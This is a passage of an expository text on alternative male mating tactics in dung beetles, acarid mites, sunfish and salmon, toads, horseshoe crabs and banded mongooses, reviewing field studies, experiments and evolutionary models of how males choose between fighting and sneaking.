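| Sample | Mean thorax width (mm) | Switchpoint (mm) | Males with horns |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 1996 | 5.03 | 5.01 | 50% |
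| North Carolina, 1997 | 5.09 | 4.99 | 66% |
| Western Australia, 1997 | 4.99 | 5.35 | 20% |
| Western Australia, 1998 | 5.10 | 5.29 | 31% |
| North Carolina, laboratory | 4.75 | 4.95 | 32% |
| Western Australia, laboratory | 4.76 | 5.30 | 8% |

The switchpoints differed by about 0.3 mm in the field. On the fitted curves for 1997 and 1998, a male 5.15 mm wide would have horns of about 3.4 mm in North Carolina and 1.1 mm in Western Australia. The difference in switchpoints persisted in the laboratory, which is good evidence that the populations differ genetically, as the environmental threshold model allows.

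Selection is only one possible reason for the difference. The founders of the American population may have happened to carry genes for a low switchpoint. Chance could also have affected the Australian population, because some of the beetles were released in regions or seasons in which they were unlikely to survive.

If selection was responsible, crowding is the most likely cause, although all the evidence for this is correlational. Moczek and colleagues found a consistent regional difference in population density but none in the range of body sizes. A guarding male in a dense population meets more challengers, so perhaps only the largest males benefit from fighting, and selection should then raise the switchpoint. Buzatto and colleagues note that data from several populations of *O. taurus* fit this prediction. They also cite a comparison of 14 dung beetle species in which horns seemed less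 likely to evolve where crowding was greater.

But crowding could also favour good fighters because they meet rivals more often, as Tomkins and Brown proposed in 2004 for earwigs, whose males fight with forceps. The two arguments are compatible if crowding makes fighting worthwhile for fewer males but makes good weapons more useful to those that still fight. Buzatto and colleagues tested the idea about weapons in *O. taurus* and found that horned sons had longer horns when their mothers had perceived a dense population.

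### Mites that kill their rivals

Acarid mites, tiny relatives of spiders, live on bulbs, stored food and other rich but short-lived supplies. In several species, some males become fighters, whose thick, sharply pointed third pair of legs can puncture a rival's body. The others, called scramblers, have ordinary legs and look for females without attacking other males.

As in the beetles, heavier juveniles are more likely to become fighters. In *Sancassania berlesei* and *Rhizoglyphus echinopus*, though, airborne chemicals from a dense colony can suppress the fighter form completely, so fighters develop only in small colonies. Juveniles are sensitive to these chemicals early in their last stage before adulthood.

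In 1993, Jacek Radwan investigated why this might be adaptive in *S. berlesei*. Radwan, Łukasiewicz and Twardawa (2014) summarise the result in *Colony size, but not density, affects survival and mating success*. Fighters often died in combat, but in small colonies their better access to females made up for this. In large, dense colonies scramblers fought less often, survived better and had more offspring.

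The likely reason is that a fighter gains most by killing every rival and keeping the females to himself. Suppose he has to fight all his rivals in turn and wins each fight with probability 0.8. He then succeeds 80% of the time with one rival, 51% with three, and less than 4% with 15. If this explanation is right, the number of rivals matters regardless of how closely they live together. But Radwan's larger colonies were also denser, so his experiment could not separate the effect of number from that of density.

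Radwan and colleagues separated them in *R. echinopus*. They first raised juveniles in groups of 4 to 18 and found that fewer became fighters in larger groups, with the two forms about equally common in groups of 6 to 12. They then took newly adult mites from groups of eight and set up colonies with equal numbers of males and females, and equal numbers of fighters and scramblers. In one experiment they varied the number of mites at a constant density. In the other they kept the number at eight and varied the width of the tube.

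| Mites in colony | Mites per cm² | Days observed | Mean survival of fighters (days) | Mean survival of scramblers (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 13 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| 32 | 16 | 13 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 16 | 15 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 34 | 15 | 12.5 | 12.7 |

Fighters outlived scramblers only in the smallest colonies, where their mating success relative to scramblers was also highest. In 17 of the 40 colonies of four, the fighter killed the other male and monopolised the females. This happened in one of the 20 colonies of eight and in none of the ten colonies of 32.

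Density had no significant effect on the relative survival or mating success of fighters. Fighters lived longer at high density, although Radwan and colleagues had predicted the reverse.

The experiment does not separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of more armed rivals, because larger colonies had more of both. A colony of four contained one fighter, a colony of eight contained two, and a colony of 32 contained eight. Armed rivals seem to have been the main danger, since 10 of the 12 fights that observers saw in the largest colonies on the first day were between two fighters. Radwan and colleagues acknowledge that a lone fighter in a large colony might escape most of this danger, but add that he would still be unable to monopolise the females.

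### Different mites, different rules

A third species, *R. robini*, suggests that males evolve to use a social cue only where it is useful. Radwan and Klimas found in 2001 that colony size made no significant difference to the relative success of its fighters and scramblers, and crowding during development does not affect which form a male takes. In the other two species, colony size affects both the relative success of the two forms and which one a male takes. Three species, two of them from the same genus, are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what an adaptive explanation predicts. It is unclear why colony size should not matter in *R. robini*. Its scramblers have slightly shorter, stouter legs and may be too slow to escape from fighters even in a large colony, but nobody had tested this idea when Radwan and colleagues reviewed it.

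Stewart, Draaijer and colleagues (2019) note in *The role of genetic diversity in the evolution and maintenance* that more and better food still makes *R. robini* juveniles larger and increases the share that become fighters. They also report heritability estimates for the male form ranging from 0.18 to more than 1. True heritability cannot exceed 1, so some of these estimates must be unreliable.

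Weapons have drawbacks even for a male that is never injured. Van den Beuken, Duinmeijer and Smallegange (2018), in *Costs of weaponry*, measured the offspring of *R. robini* males that they had fed or starved, and of males that mated up to three times in succession. Scramblers sired more offspring than fighters. However, *Life-history consequences of bidirectional selection for male morph* describes fighters as the form with the higher fitness. Both claims can be true if fighters mate more often and scramblers sire more offspring per mating.

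Croll, Egas and Smallegange (2018), in *An eco‐evolutionary feedback loop between population dynamics and fighter expression*, combined such costs in a model of the species. The model includes a version of the hawk-dove game in which two males compete for a female. A fighter has a 0.8 chance of mating against a scrambler and 0.15 against another fighter. A scrambler has a 0.2 chance against a fighter and 0.5 against another scrambler. With these payoffs alone, the two forms would do equally well if six in seven males were fighters.

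But scramblers in the model mature in 12.6 days, while fighters take 14.4. Scramblers also have a 0.96 chance of surviving each day as adults, compared with 0.95 for fighters, so their adult lives last 25 days on average instead of 20. Both differences reduce the share of fighters that selection can maintain. Croll and colleagues then allowed fighters to kill. When fighters killed other fighters, the two forms could coexist under a wider range of conditions, because the killing reduced the fitness of fighters. This effect could disappear if the killers also benefited, for instance by eating their victims and producing more young.

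Killing may also affect the whole population. Fighters of *S. berlesei* injure nearby females as well as males, and *Sexual Selection Associated With an Aggressive Male Phenotype Reduces Population Size* reports that the fighter form hinders recovery after heat stress. The simulations of evolutionary rescue in the previous section did not include this kind of damage.

Selection for weapons seems to affect females differently in different species. *Life History Consequences of the Prevalence of Aggressive Males Carrying Costly Weapons* cites two experiments with opposite results. In *R. robini*, females from lines selected for fighters laid fewer eggs than females from lines selected for scramblers. In *R. echinopus*, lines selected for thicker fighting legs were more fecund than unselected lines. The comparisons differ slightly, because the first used scrambler lines and the second used unselected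 mites, but they do not support the idea that male weapons always reduce female fertility.

Mite switchpoints can evolve quickly. Radwan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a change in habitat complexity made fighting less beneficial for *R. echinopus*, and the mites evolved to produce fewer fighters. Natural populations also differ. In *Testing the status-dependent ESS* (2004), Tomkins, LeBas and colleagues compared three populations of *S. berlesei* and found that they produced different proportions of fighters at the same colony sizes, even under identical conditions.

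Predicting these changes is harder. When Smallegange and Deere removed fighters from populations of *R. robini* with overlapping generations, the switchpoint evolved as the environmental threshold model predicted, but it did not when they removed scramblers. Stewart and colleagues suspect that the removals changed the composition of the population, and that the mites adapted to this change rather than to the removals themselves.

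### What a growing male can know

A developing male needs to predict how well he would fight as an adult and how many rivals he will face. A beetle larva underground can respond to its own size but cannot compare itself with other males. Its size is a good guide to its adult status as long as rivals' sizes stay much the same from one generation to the next.

The laboratory beetles were about 0.3 mm narrower than wild beetles on average, probably because of some feature of the rearing conditions, but their switchpoints hardly changed. A North Carolina male 4.8 mm wide was slightly larger than the average male in his colony, but on the fitted curve his horns would be only about 1.2 mm long, compared with about 4 mm for the largest males. If horn growth depended on a male's status among his rivals, his horns would have been longer.

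The rule isn't completely rigid. Emlen (1997), in *Diet alters male horn allometry in the beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, found that diet can change the relation between body size and horn length. When food is poor for every larva, a male of a given size would rank higher among his rivals, so a lower switchpoint could help him. The response of *O. taurus* mothers to crowding suggests that mothers can also supply social information to their offspring.

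*S. berlesei* and *R. echinopus* respond to both body size and a direct cue to the number of rivals. They probably need the second cue because their colonies vary so much in size. A few juveniles may ride a beetle to a new site and found a colony, which can grow to thousands of mites because a female can lay hundreds of eggs. A heavy juvenile might therefore have one rival or several hundred, and he could not tell which from his weight. Dung beetles do not face such extremes as regularly, although crowding matters to them too.

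A cue has to be reliable enough to justify acting on it. Suppose that half of all males live as adults in small colonies, where a fighter's fitness is 4 and a scrambler's is 1. The other half live in large colonies, where a fighter's fitness is 1 and a scrambler's is 2. A male grows weapons if a chemical cue indicates a small colony, and the cue is correct with probability r. His expected fitness is

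½[4r + (1 − r)] + ½[2r + (1 − r)] = 1 + 2r.

A male that always became a fighter would average 2.5, so following the cue is better only if r is greater than 0.75. A cue that is right 60% of the time is better than chance, but a male that followed it would average only 2.2. He would too often become a scrambler in a small colony, which loses him 3, to avoid being a fighter in a large colony, which loses him 1. Tomkins and Hazel's requirement that a cue be better than chance is therefore only a minimum when one mistake is worse than the other.

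With the same numbers and r at 0.9, a male who cannot reverse his choice averages 2.8. He would average 3 if he could wait to choose until he met his adult rivals. The ability to change would be worth having only if it reduced his average by less than 0.2, and a male cannot easily grow horns or thickened legs at short notice. Deciding late reduces the risk of a wrong choice. The mites respond to the chemical cue in their last juvenile stage, so the colony has less time to change before they become adults.

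In the experiment by Radwan and colleagues, all the male *R. echinopus* had grown up in groups of eight. Fighters that then entered colonies of four survived almost to the end of the 13 days, while those in colonies of 32 lived about eight days on average. Scramblers lived nine or ten days in either case, so the males that had grown weapons had much more to lose from ending up in a colony of the wrong size.

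To measure this disadvantage fully, researchers would need to compare fighters and scramblers of the same competitive ability. The status-dependent model relies on an assumption about the result, as Michalczyk, Dudziak and colleagues note in *Fitness consequences of threshold trait expression subject to environmental cues* (2018). Mites suit such tests better than beetles because chemicals from a crowded colony can prevent even a heavy juvenile from becoming a fighter. Researchers can therefore produce large unarmed males, which are scarce among beetles.

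Behaviour can partly make up for a mismatch between a male's body and his situation. A hornless beetle guards a tunnel when he has no rival. A mite fighter may similarly be able to hold back from attacking when crowded, which would explain why the fighters at the highest density survived best. Radwan and colleagues suggest this, but they checked each colony only three times a day and saw too few fights to test it.

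## Sunfish and salmon: sneakers that may do as well as fighters

A sneaker fish is often small because he is young, whereas a hornless beetle is small because he ate little as a larva. The sneaker breeds while the future fighters of his generation are still growing, so his size at breeding is a poor guide to how strong he could have become. He will fertilise fewer eggs than a large male, but he is less likely to die before he breeds. Biologists have studied bluegill sunfish and salmon to find out whether the better chance of surviving to breed makes up for fertilising fewer eggs.

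### Early and late breeders in the bluegill

The bluegill is a freshwater fish that nests in crowded colonies. Taborsky and Brockmann describe two kinds of male, drawing largely on a 1982 study by Gross. One kind delays breeding until he is about seven, then builds a nest, courts a succession of females and guards the eggs and young. The other kind matures at about two and never builds a nest. At first he hides near a nest and darts in to release sperm while the owner spawns with a female. By four or five he is as large as a mature female, and he mimics one to join a spawning pair without alarming the owner.

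A male stays on one of these paths for life, although a sneaker changes his methods as he grows. Gross found that males of intermediate size do badly at both fighting and sneaking, which selects against a compromise, such as maturing at four and trying to hold a nest. In one population, males on the sneaking path grow much more slowly between the ages of two and four than males that will later build nests, presumably because reproduction diverts energy from growth.

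When Taborsky and Brockmann reviewed the evidence, nobody had established how much the choice of path is inherited. They thought young males probably switch between the paths according to their size.

### Why whole lives matter

Counting matings in one season would greatly overstate the success of nesting males. In a hypothetical group of 100 males aged two, 20 sneak and 80 wait until they are seven to build nests. If 70% of the males on each path survive each year, only about 13 of the 80 will live long enough to nest. If those 13 father 80% of the young and the sneakers father the other 20%, each nesting male has about six times as many offspring as each sneaker. But the other 67 males that waited died without breeding, so averaged over all 80, waiting gives a male exactly as many offspring as sneaking.

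The same reasoning works for any numbers, because every young fish has one father. Let q be the share of young males that take the sneaking path, and h the share of the next generation that sneakers father. If the average male has a fitness of 1, males on the sneaking path average h/q and males on the nesting path average (1 − h)/(1 − q). These averages are equal only when h equals q. The males must be counted before mortality differs between the two paths, because a count of breeding adults leaves out males that died before they could breed.

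Frequency-dependent selection could make h and q equal. If 40% of young males became sneakers, they would have to compete for the same nests and might father only 30% of the offspring. Sneakers would then average 0.75 and nesters 1.17. If only 10% became sneakers and they fathered 15% of the offspring, sneakers would average 1.5 and nesters 0.94. Gross published a field study of frequency-dependent selection in male bluegills in 1991, and five years later could count only one other, of goldeneye ducks that lay eggs in each other's nests.

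If young bluegills choose a path by their size, though, the paths need not have equal average success, as with any conditional rule. The comparison may also differ between populations. In another one, female mimics and nesting males both breed at an average age of six, so the mimics' head start may matter less there. Sneakers' offspring also grow faster than those of nesting males, so counting fertilised eggs could underestimate the success of sneaking if fast growth helps young fish survive.

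### Jacks and hooknoses

Coho salmon hatch in rivers, migrate to the Pacific and return to breed once before they die. In the rivers of coastal Oregon, all the females and most of the males spend 18 months at sea and return at age three. These males, called hooknoses after the shape of their snouts, usually fight for a place beside a female. Other males, called jacks, return at age two after six months at sea. They are much smaller and usually hide near a spawning pair, then dash in as the female releases her eggs.

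Many biologists had regarded jacks as abnormal. In an early theoretical chapter, Gross argued that early-maturing males could have the same fitness as late-maturing ones, and in 1985 he published an estimate of the two types' relative fitness in coho. *Two Kinds of Male Salmon*, a news report on that study, describes the method. Gross caught males on their way upstream, then measured, tagged and released them. Observers on the bank recorded whether each male fought for a position near a female or sneaked. Small males that tried to fight almost always lost, and large males that tried to sneak were usually too big to hide. Gross combined mating success with survival to maturity and how long males lived on the spawning grounds, and estimated that jacks were 95% as successful as hooknoses.

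He concluded that the two life histories were maintained as a "mixed evolutionarily stable strategy", by which he meant inherited types kept in balance by frequency-dependent selection. In his later terminology, these types would be alternative strategies.

The 95% figure is less precise than it looks because it is the product of several estimates, and an error in any of them changes the result. For example, if Gross had overestimated the jacks' survival advantage by a quarter, the true figure would be 76%. Observers on the bank also could not tell which male had fertilised the eggs.

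### A test with genetic parentage

Genetic methods have since removed the doubt about paternity. *Reproductive success of jack and full-size males in a wild coho salmon* (King, Tallmon and colleagues, 2023) studied a population at Auke Creek in Alaska, where a weir lets staff handle every returning fish. The researchers sampled nearly 8,000 adults over 11 years and matched returning offspring with their parents. They measured a male's success by how many of his offspring survived to return as adults, which also captures any difference in the quality of the young.

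Jacks averaged 0.7 returning offspring and full-size males averaged 1.1. With all years pooled, a jack was 57% as successful as a full-size male. There were still enough jacks to father 23% of the returning offspring.

These averages include the many males that left no returning offspring, so Shuster's objection about unmated males does not apply to them. Leaving those males out at Auke Creek would have overstated the sneakers' relative success. Among males with at least one returning offspring, jacks averaged 3.0 and full-size males 4.0, so jacks would have appeared 75% as successful.

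The 57% applies only to males that lived to breed. At Auke Creek, a full-size male spends about six months longer at sea than a jack. If fewer than 57 in 100 males survive those extra months, a young male has at least as many offspring on average by becoming a jack. King and colleagues think that mortality at sea probably evens out the average success of the two life histories over the long term, but they did not measure it. The extra mortality might have to be somewhat higher than this suggests, because a count of returning offspring already includes part of the jacks' survival advantage. Sons of jacks tend to be jacks too, so they are more likely to survive the sea and be counted.

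The study also bears on frequency dependence, because the share of jacks varied greatly from year to year.

| Year | Jacks as a share of breeding males | Success of a jack relative to a full-size male |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 21% | 0.32 |
| 2012 | 25% | 0.96 |
| 2014 | 28% | 0.51 |
| 2013 | 39% | 0.53 |
| 2009 | 46% | 0.34 |
| 2011 | 64% | 0.25 |
| 2010 | 74% | 0.23 |

Jacks did worst in the two years when they were most common, as expected under frequency-dependent selection, but they also did badly in 2015, when they were rarest. King and colleagues did not regard the seven years of data as evidence of a correlation between how common jacks were and how well they did. Jacks tended to do relatively better in years with more females, which could account for some of the pattern. King and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with Chinook salmon that reported evidence of frequency dependence.

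Even if frequency dependence pushes a salmon population towards a balance between the tactics, the population may seldom reach it. Jacks breed beside full-size males that mostly belong to a different cohort, so when a large cohort follows a small one, there will be unusually many jacks for each full-size male, even if the rule that determines which males become jacks has not changed. In *Recruitment variation disrupts the stability of alternative life histories*, DeFilippo, Schindler and colleagues (2018) studied sockeye salmon at Frazer Lake in Alaska, where jacks had become unusually common, and found that variation in the number of young fish joining the population can upset the balance.

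### Inherited switchpoints

The averages have to be equal only if jacks and hooknoses are separate inherited types. Young, Cluney and Weir (2020), in *Fisheries‐induced evolution of alternative male life history tactics in Coho salmon*, give two reasons to doubt that they are. Jacks are rare or absent in northern populations, where young salmon grow slowly. Hatcheries that breed only from hooknoses keep producing jacks, because their well-fed young grow much faster than wild ones.

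Young and colleagues also find fault with Gross's later model, in which every male follows the same conditional rule. Jacks father more jacks than hooknoses do, and studies of several salmon species suggest that males inherit different switchpoints. Young and colleagues therefore prefer the environmental threshold model, applied to a juvenile's size or condition at a certain age. In the slow-growing northern populations few males reach even the lowest threshold, while in a hatchery some males exceed the highest.

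In Atlantic salmon, the two kinds of male differ even more in size. Lepais and colleagues photographed a 7 g early-maturing male beside a 2.8 kg sea-going male. In their experiment, the share of sons that matured early ranged from 10% to 93% across families and parts of the channel. Growth and inheritance both contributed to this variation.

The downstream part of the channel was sunnier, and fish grew faster there. In one family with a sea-going father, 27% of the sons matured early upstream and 64% downstream. Their estimated thresholds were much the same in both places, but more of the downstream fish had grown past them. Half-brothers with the same mother but an early-maturing father had lower thresholds, and 75% of them matured early upstream and 92% downstream. Early maturation in these fish is conditional because it depends on growth, but a male's father had a large influence on how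 much growth it took.

Lepais and colleagues also searched the genomes of two of the families. One region of chromosome 25 accounted for about a fifth of the variation in thresholds and had no detectable effect on weight in spring, so selection could probably change the threshold without changing growth. A region of chromosome 19 seemed to affect both growth and early maturation. Other experiments have found smaller differences between the sons of early-maturing and sea-going fathers, such as 25% against 15% in one laboratory study. At least one study of a natural population found no genetic effect.

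The two tactics can be equally fit even if growth thresholds are inherited. *The evolution of alternative mating strategies in variable environments* proposes a model in which many genes influence the growth thresholds for early maturation, and frequency-dependent selection keeps the two tactics equally fit across a range of frequencies, not just one.

### What happened when fishing stopped

If switchpoints are heritable, a change in survival at sea should eventually alter the share of jacks, even if nothing changes on the spawning grounds. Until 1993 a commercial fishery off Oregon caught coho in their third year, and so took hooknoses but not jacks. Young and colleagues compared breeding males in 46 populations from 1981 to 1993 with those in the ten years after the fishery closed. The share of jacks was higher during the fishery in 43 of the populations, by about nine percentage points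 on average.

Fishing could also have raised the share of jacks directly, without evolution, by removing hooknoses. If a fishery catches half the hooknoses in a population of 80 hooknoses and 20 jacks, the share of jacks rises at once from 20% to 33%. Young and colleagues give several reasons why this direct effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The share of jacks was no higher in years of heavier fishing. In 27 of the 30 populations with longer records, it rose between 1950 and 1993, although fishing eased after a peak in the 1970s. After the closure, the density of three-year-olds on the spawning grounds increased, while the density of jacks, if anything, fell.

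The case for evolution is good but incomplete. There were no unfished populations for comparison, and the fall in jack density was so slight that a model with no change fitted the data almost as well. Fewer spawners also leave fewer young, which may grow faster and so become jacks. Ten years is little more than three coho generations, so evolution would have had to be rapid to explain the whole drop.

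### Strong juveniles that become sneakers

By 1996 Gross no longer thought that jacks and hooknoses had to be equally successful. He noted that the faster-growing juveniles become jacks, so the males that sneak probably have the highest status. Selection should favour a rule that turns fast-growing juveniles into jacks only if these males gain more by sneaking than by fighting. If fast-growing males also do at least as well as slow-growing ones at either tactic, jacks must have higher average fitness than hooknoses.

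Gross inferred this advantage from the theory and did not measure it, so it cannot also serve as a test of the theory. His earlier estimate put jacks slightly behind hooknoses, though the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a small lead. The argument also relies on growth in fresh water as a measure of status, but a hooknose does much of his growing at sea, so a fast-growing juvenile might have become a formidable hooknose or only an average one. Variation in thresholds also weakens the link between fast growth and becoming a jack. At Auke Creek, most jacks had spent two years in fresh water and returned at three, the same age as full-size males that had gone to sea a year younger. Such a jack may have been large when he left the lake because he had stayed longer, not because he grew faster.

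It is unclear whether jacks do better than hooknoses over a lifetime, about as well, or somewhat worse, but the evidence counts against the idea that a male sneaks because he has failed as a fighter. Young and colleagues describe the juveniles that will become jacks as large and dominant, and note that competition in a crowded stream does little to slow their growth. A jack that hides from a hooknose on the spawning grounds may, as a juvenile, have dominated males that later became hooknoses.

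## Toads, horseshoe crabs and mongooses: tactics that change in adult life

Many animals can change tactic as adults, unlike horned beetles and bluegills, which are committed to one path before they breed. Lucas and Howard's *Modeling alternative mating tactics as dynamic games* cites a study of green tree frogs in which males went from satellite to caller in seconds. When tactics are this flexible, researchers can change a male's circumstances and see whether he switches.

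### Natterjack toads and their neighbours

A satellite toad stays silent, which saves energy and exposes him less to predators, but he needs a caller nearby to attract females.

Male natterjack toads fight over calling sites at the edge of a pond, and the larger male tends to win. Large males also have deeper calls. In a small population that Arak studied in 1980, one male mated with seven females and two males with none. The males with the deepest calls were the most successful, even after he allowed for other differences between them. But females showed no preference when he offered them synthetic calls of different pitch, so he looked at whether pitch affected other males.

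Arak placed a loudspeaker about a metre from each calling male and played a synthetic call for five minutes. The call had the pitch of either the largest or the smallest males at the site, at the same loudness. More males swam away from the deep call, and more attacked the high one by jumping on the loudspeaker. Because he changed only the pitch, the experiment is good evidence that males use pitch to judge a rival. To conclude that a toad also compares the rival with himself, we would need to see large males stand their ground against a call that drives small males away. The larger male was the attacker in 56 of 92 natural fights, which fits this idea loosely but is only a correlation.

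A male that swims away from a rival has not necessarily become a satellite. *Callers and satellites* (Lucas, Howard and Palmer, 1996) describes Arak's 1988 work on natterjack toads, in which males switched between calling and satellite behaviour. Arak modelled which tactic a male should choose, given the size or attractiveness of the males around him and how common each tactic was.

As a simplified example, suppose a satellite toad intercepts 30% of the females that approach his calling neighbour. If the neighbour attracts ten females in a season, the satellite gets three. A male whose own calls would attract only two should therefore be a satellite, while one who would attract five should call. If more satellites gather and each one's share falls to 15%, or 1.5 females, the male who could attract two should call as well. The choice also depends on the neighbour, so the same toad might call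 beside a weak one and fall silent beside a strong one.

### A choice made every night

A male toad's energy reserves matter as well as his attractiveness. Calling takes a lot of energy, and a toad that calls tonight may be too weak to call next week. Lucas and colleagues therefore modelled the choice of whether to call as a dynamic game. The model is dynamic because each night's behaviour changes the male's energy reserves and so his later options, and it is a game because his payoff depends on what other males do.

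A male in the model has up to 30 units of energy and chooses each day among calling, being a satellite, foraging and hiding. In the basic version, calling uses 2.5 units on average, being a satellite or hiding uses 1, and foraging adds 4. A male with full reserves can therefore call for 12 nights in a row or be a satellite for 30.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the season, because the value of saving energy depends on how many nights remain. Suppose, with simpler numbers, that a night of calling brings one mating and uses 3 units of energy, a night as a satellite brings 0.4 matings and uses 1, and a night of foraging brings no matings and adds 3. On the last night, a male with 2 units does not have enough energy to call, so he should be a satellite. A male with 2 units and two nights left should forage first, because he can then call on the last night and get one mating,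 whereas two nights as a satellite would bring him 0.8.

In this example, the satellite's payoff is fixed, but in a real chorus it depends on the number of callers. Lucas and Howard start by guessing how many males call and how many are satellites on each night. They find the best rule for a single male in that population, then simulate a population in which every male follows it. This changes the numbers of callers and satellites, so they repeat the calculation until they reach an evolutionarily stable strategy, a rule that is best for a single male when all the others follow it.

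The example has 1,000 males, aged one or two years, and a season of up to 50 days. One-year-old callers attract 70% as many females as two-year-old callers. In the first three cases below, satellites of either age are half as successful as two-year-old callers.

| Conditions | Two-year-old males | One-year-old males |
|---|---|---|
| Most days suit breeding | Call with high reserves, forage with low | Satellites with high reserves, forage with low |
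| Same, but calling costs 40% more | Call with high reserves, satellites with intermediate, forage with low | Similar, but never call late in the season |
| Few days suit breeding | Call on the good days | Usually call on the good days, with some satellites early in the season |
| Most days suit breeding, but satellites are 80% as successful as callers | Stay away until late in the season, then call or, with low reserves, become satellites | Stay away until late in the season, then become satellites if reserves allow |

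Age matters in the model because a one-year-old may live to breed again, when his calls will attract more females. His chance of surviving the winter depends on the energy he has left, so he benefits from saving it. Two-year-olds won't breed again, so they become willing to join the chorus with lower reserves as the season nears its end, while one-year-olds come to need higher reserves.

Density also affects the choice. In good weather, males with low reserves leave the chorus to feed. The smaller chorus attracts fewer females and puts each remaining male at greater risk from predators, so males with plenty of energy leave too. The chorus therefore forms and breaks up every few days even if the weather stays the same.

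When satellites are 80% as successful as callers, the chorus lasts only nine days. Every male would have higher fitness if they all called early in the season, but a male that sometimes acted as a satellite could then invade. Callers would then do better to stay away, leaving satellites with no callers to exploit. Similarly, in the hawk-dove game, everyone does worse at the stable mixture than in a population of doves.

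These results are predictions for a composite animal whose traits Lucas and colleagues took from several species, because nobody had measured all of them in any one. Lucas and Howard cite two experiments in which a male's energy affected how long he stayed in a chorus, but also two studies that cast doubt on this. Lucas and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence for natterjacks. Energy limited attendance in one study, but they give Arak's work as a counterexample. Even a clear effect on attendance would not show that energy determines whether a male calls or becomes a satellite once he is in the chorus.

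### Horseshoe crabs that cannot hold on

American horseshoe crabs spawn on beaches at high tide. Some males grip a female at sea with modified claws and come ashore attached to her. Others arrive alone and crowd around a nesting pair as satellites. The female lays her eggs in the sand, where sperm from any of these males can reach them.

Paternity tests on pairs with one satellite showed that the satellite fertilised 40% of the eggs on average and the attached male 51%. Another 4% were fertilised by neither male, and the tests could not assign the remaining 5%. The satellite's share ranged from 0 to 88%, depending partly on where he sat. Brockmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Mating Tactics of the American Horseshoe Crab (Limulus polyphemus)*, report that satellites do best over the channels that carry water in under the female's shell. When two satellites are present, they do better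 than the attached male.

Brockmann and colleagues think that attached males have higher success overall than satellites, even though these shares are nearly equal. Many pairs attract no satellites, so the attached male has no competition, whereas a satellite can join several pairs in a week but always has to compete.

Attached males tend to have shells in better condition than satellites do, though the two groups do not differ in size. Adults no longer moult, so their shells darken, become pitted and pick up other animals over time, which makes shell condition a guide to age. Researchers at Seahorse Key in Florida marked 252 males and saw each return at least three times. Of the males in the best condition, 40% were attached on most visits and 24% were unattached on most visits; for those in the worst condition, the figures were 7% and 61%.

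This correlation has two possible explanations. Males in poor condition might follow a rule that sends them ashore as satellites, or any male might come ashore if he fails to find a female, with worn males failing more often. To test these explanations, Brockmann (2002), in *An experimental approach to altering mating tactics in male horseshoe crabs*, put small plastic bags over males' claws so that the males could not attach to females. If not having a female were enough to make a male become a satellite, bagged males in good and poor condition should have come ashore equally often.

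Among the 225 male horseshoe crabs in the experiment, those in poor condition were much more likely to come ashore as satellites, while those in good condition tended to stay at sea, apparently still searching for females. Size made no difference, but being attached to a female before the experiment did, so condition was not the only influence.

Brockmann's experiment with bags shows that losing the ability to attach does not by itself turn a male into a satellite. It leaves open whether poor condition does, because the bags changed only the males' ability to attach. Older males could differ from younger ones in ways other than energy, such as experience or eyesight, so a stronger test would change the condition of males of the same age.

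An earlier experiment also suggests that satellites are not simply males that have temporarily lost a mate. Researchers removed attached males from their females and compared them with males that had arrived alone. On the next high tide, 11% of the detached males returned unattached, as did 49% of the males that had arrived alone. In a wading pool with unpaired females, 36% of the detached males paired within five minutes, while none of the other males did. The males had sorted themselves into the two groups before the researchers separated any pairs, so the cause of the difference remains open.

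Brockmann and colleagues conclude from the bag experiment that satellites are not making the best of a bad job, by which they mean coming ashore only because they cannot find or keep a female. In the sense used for Gross's model, the phrase may still fit old males that do better as satellites than they would by trying to attach.

Brockmann and colleagues suggest that older males cannot endure the fasting that comes with staying attached, although nobody had tested this directly when they wrote. An attached male cannot dig for food, and the female's body gets in the way of his mouth. Satellites produced 57% more waste than attached males and had fuller guts. Both kinds of male ate equal amounts when researchers fed them, which suggests that attached males are not simply less hungry. Attachment lasts about four days on average in Florida but can last for weeks.

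Mattei, Beekey and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive behavior in horseshoe crabs*, found that male condition played no role in mating behaviour in sparse populations in Connecticut. About 18% of females on the spawning beaches were single, so even a worn male may have had a fair chance of finding a mate, and there were fewer pairs for satellites to join. This comparison between populations is observational, but it is consistent with males adjusting their tactics to density as well as condition.

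### Mongooses that lose their place

Banded mongooses live in groups with about two males for every female, and several females come into season at once. Some males act as guards, each following one female closely and driving off rivals. Others act as sneakers, waiting for a guard to become distracted or for the female to get away. Most males do neither. In *Strategic use of male alternative reproductive tactics in cooperatively breeding banded mongoose*, Birch, Nichols and colleagues (2025) followed 320 males in Uganda from birth to death and analysed 3,638 transitions from one breeding event to the next.

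They tested whether young males sneak only until they are strong enough to guard. If so, inactive males should usually start sneaking before they guard. The table gives the estimated probabilities for males that survived to the next event. The probability of remaining inactive is one minus the sum of the other two.

| Tactic at one event | Guards at the next | Sneaks at the next | Inactive at the next |
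|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Sneaking | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Inactive | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Inactive males were more than twice as likely to start guarding as to start sneaking, which counts against the stepping-stone idea. Males guarded more often as they became older and heavier relative to the rest of their group. Guards were most likely to switch to sneaking when they were relatively young or light. A guard 200 g below the group average had a 0.16 chance of sneaking at the next event, compared with 0.06 for one 400 g above it.

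Birch and colleagues conclude that sneakers are typically guards displaced by stronger rivals, but the probabilities only partly support this. A guard is more likely than an inactive male to become a sneaker, but the average group had 11.6 inactive males and only 3.3 guards. At those numbers, about twice as many new sneakers would come from the inactive males as from the guards, although some of the inactive males may have guarded earlier. Among the youngest inactive males, the few that became active were also more likely to sneak than to guard. A few males may therefore sneak first and guard later, even though most wait until they can guard.

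The paternity results help to explain why so many males wait. Birch and colleagues identified the fathers of 57 litters whose mothers had attracted both a guard and at least one sneaker. A guard had a 0.40 chance of fathering young in the litter, and a sneaker had a 0.12 chance. Guards and sneakers each lost about 2.3% of their body weight during a breeding event, while inactive males lost none. For a small male that still has to grow, staying inactive may be better than either tactic.

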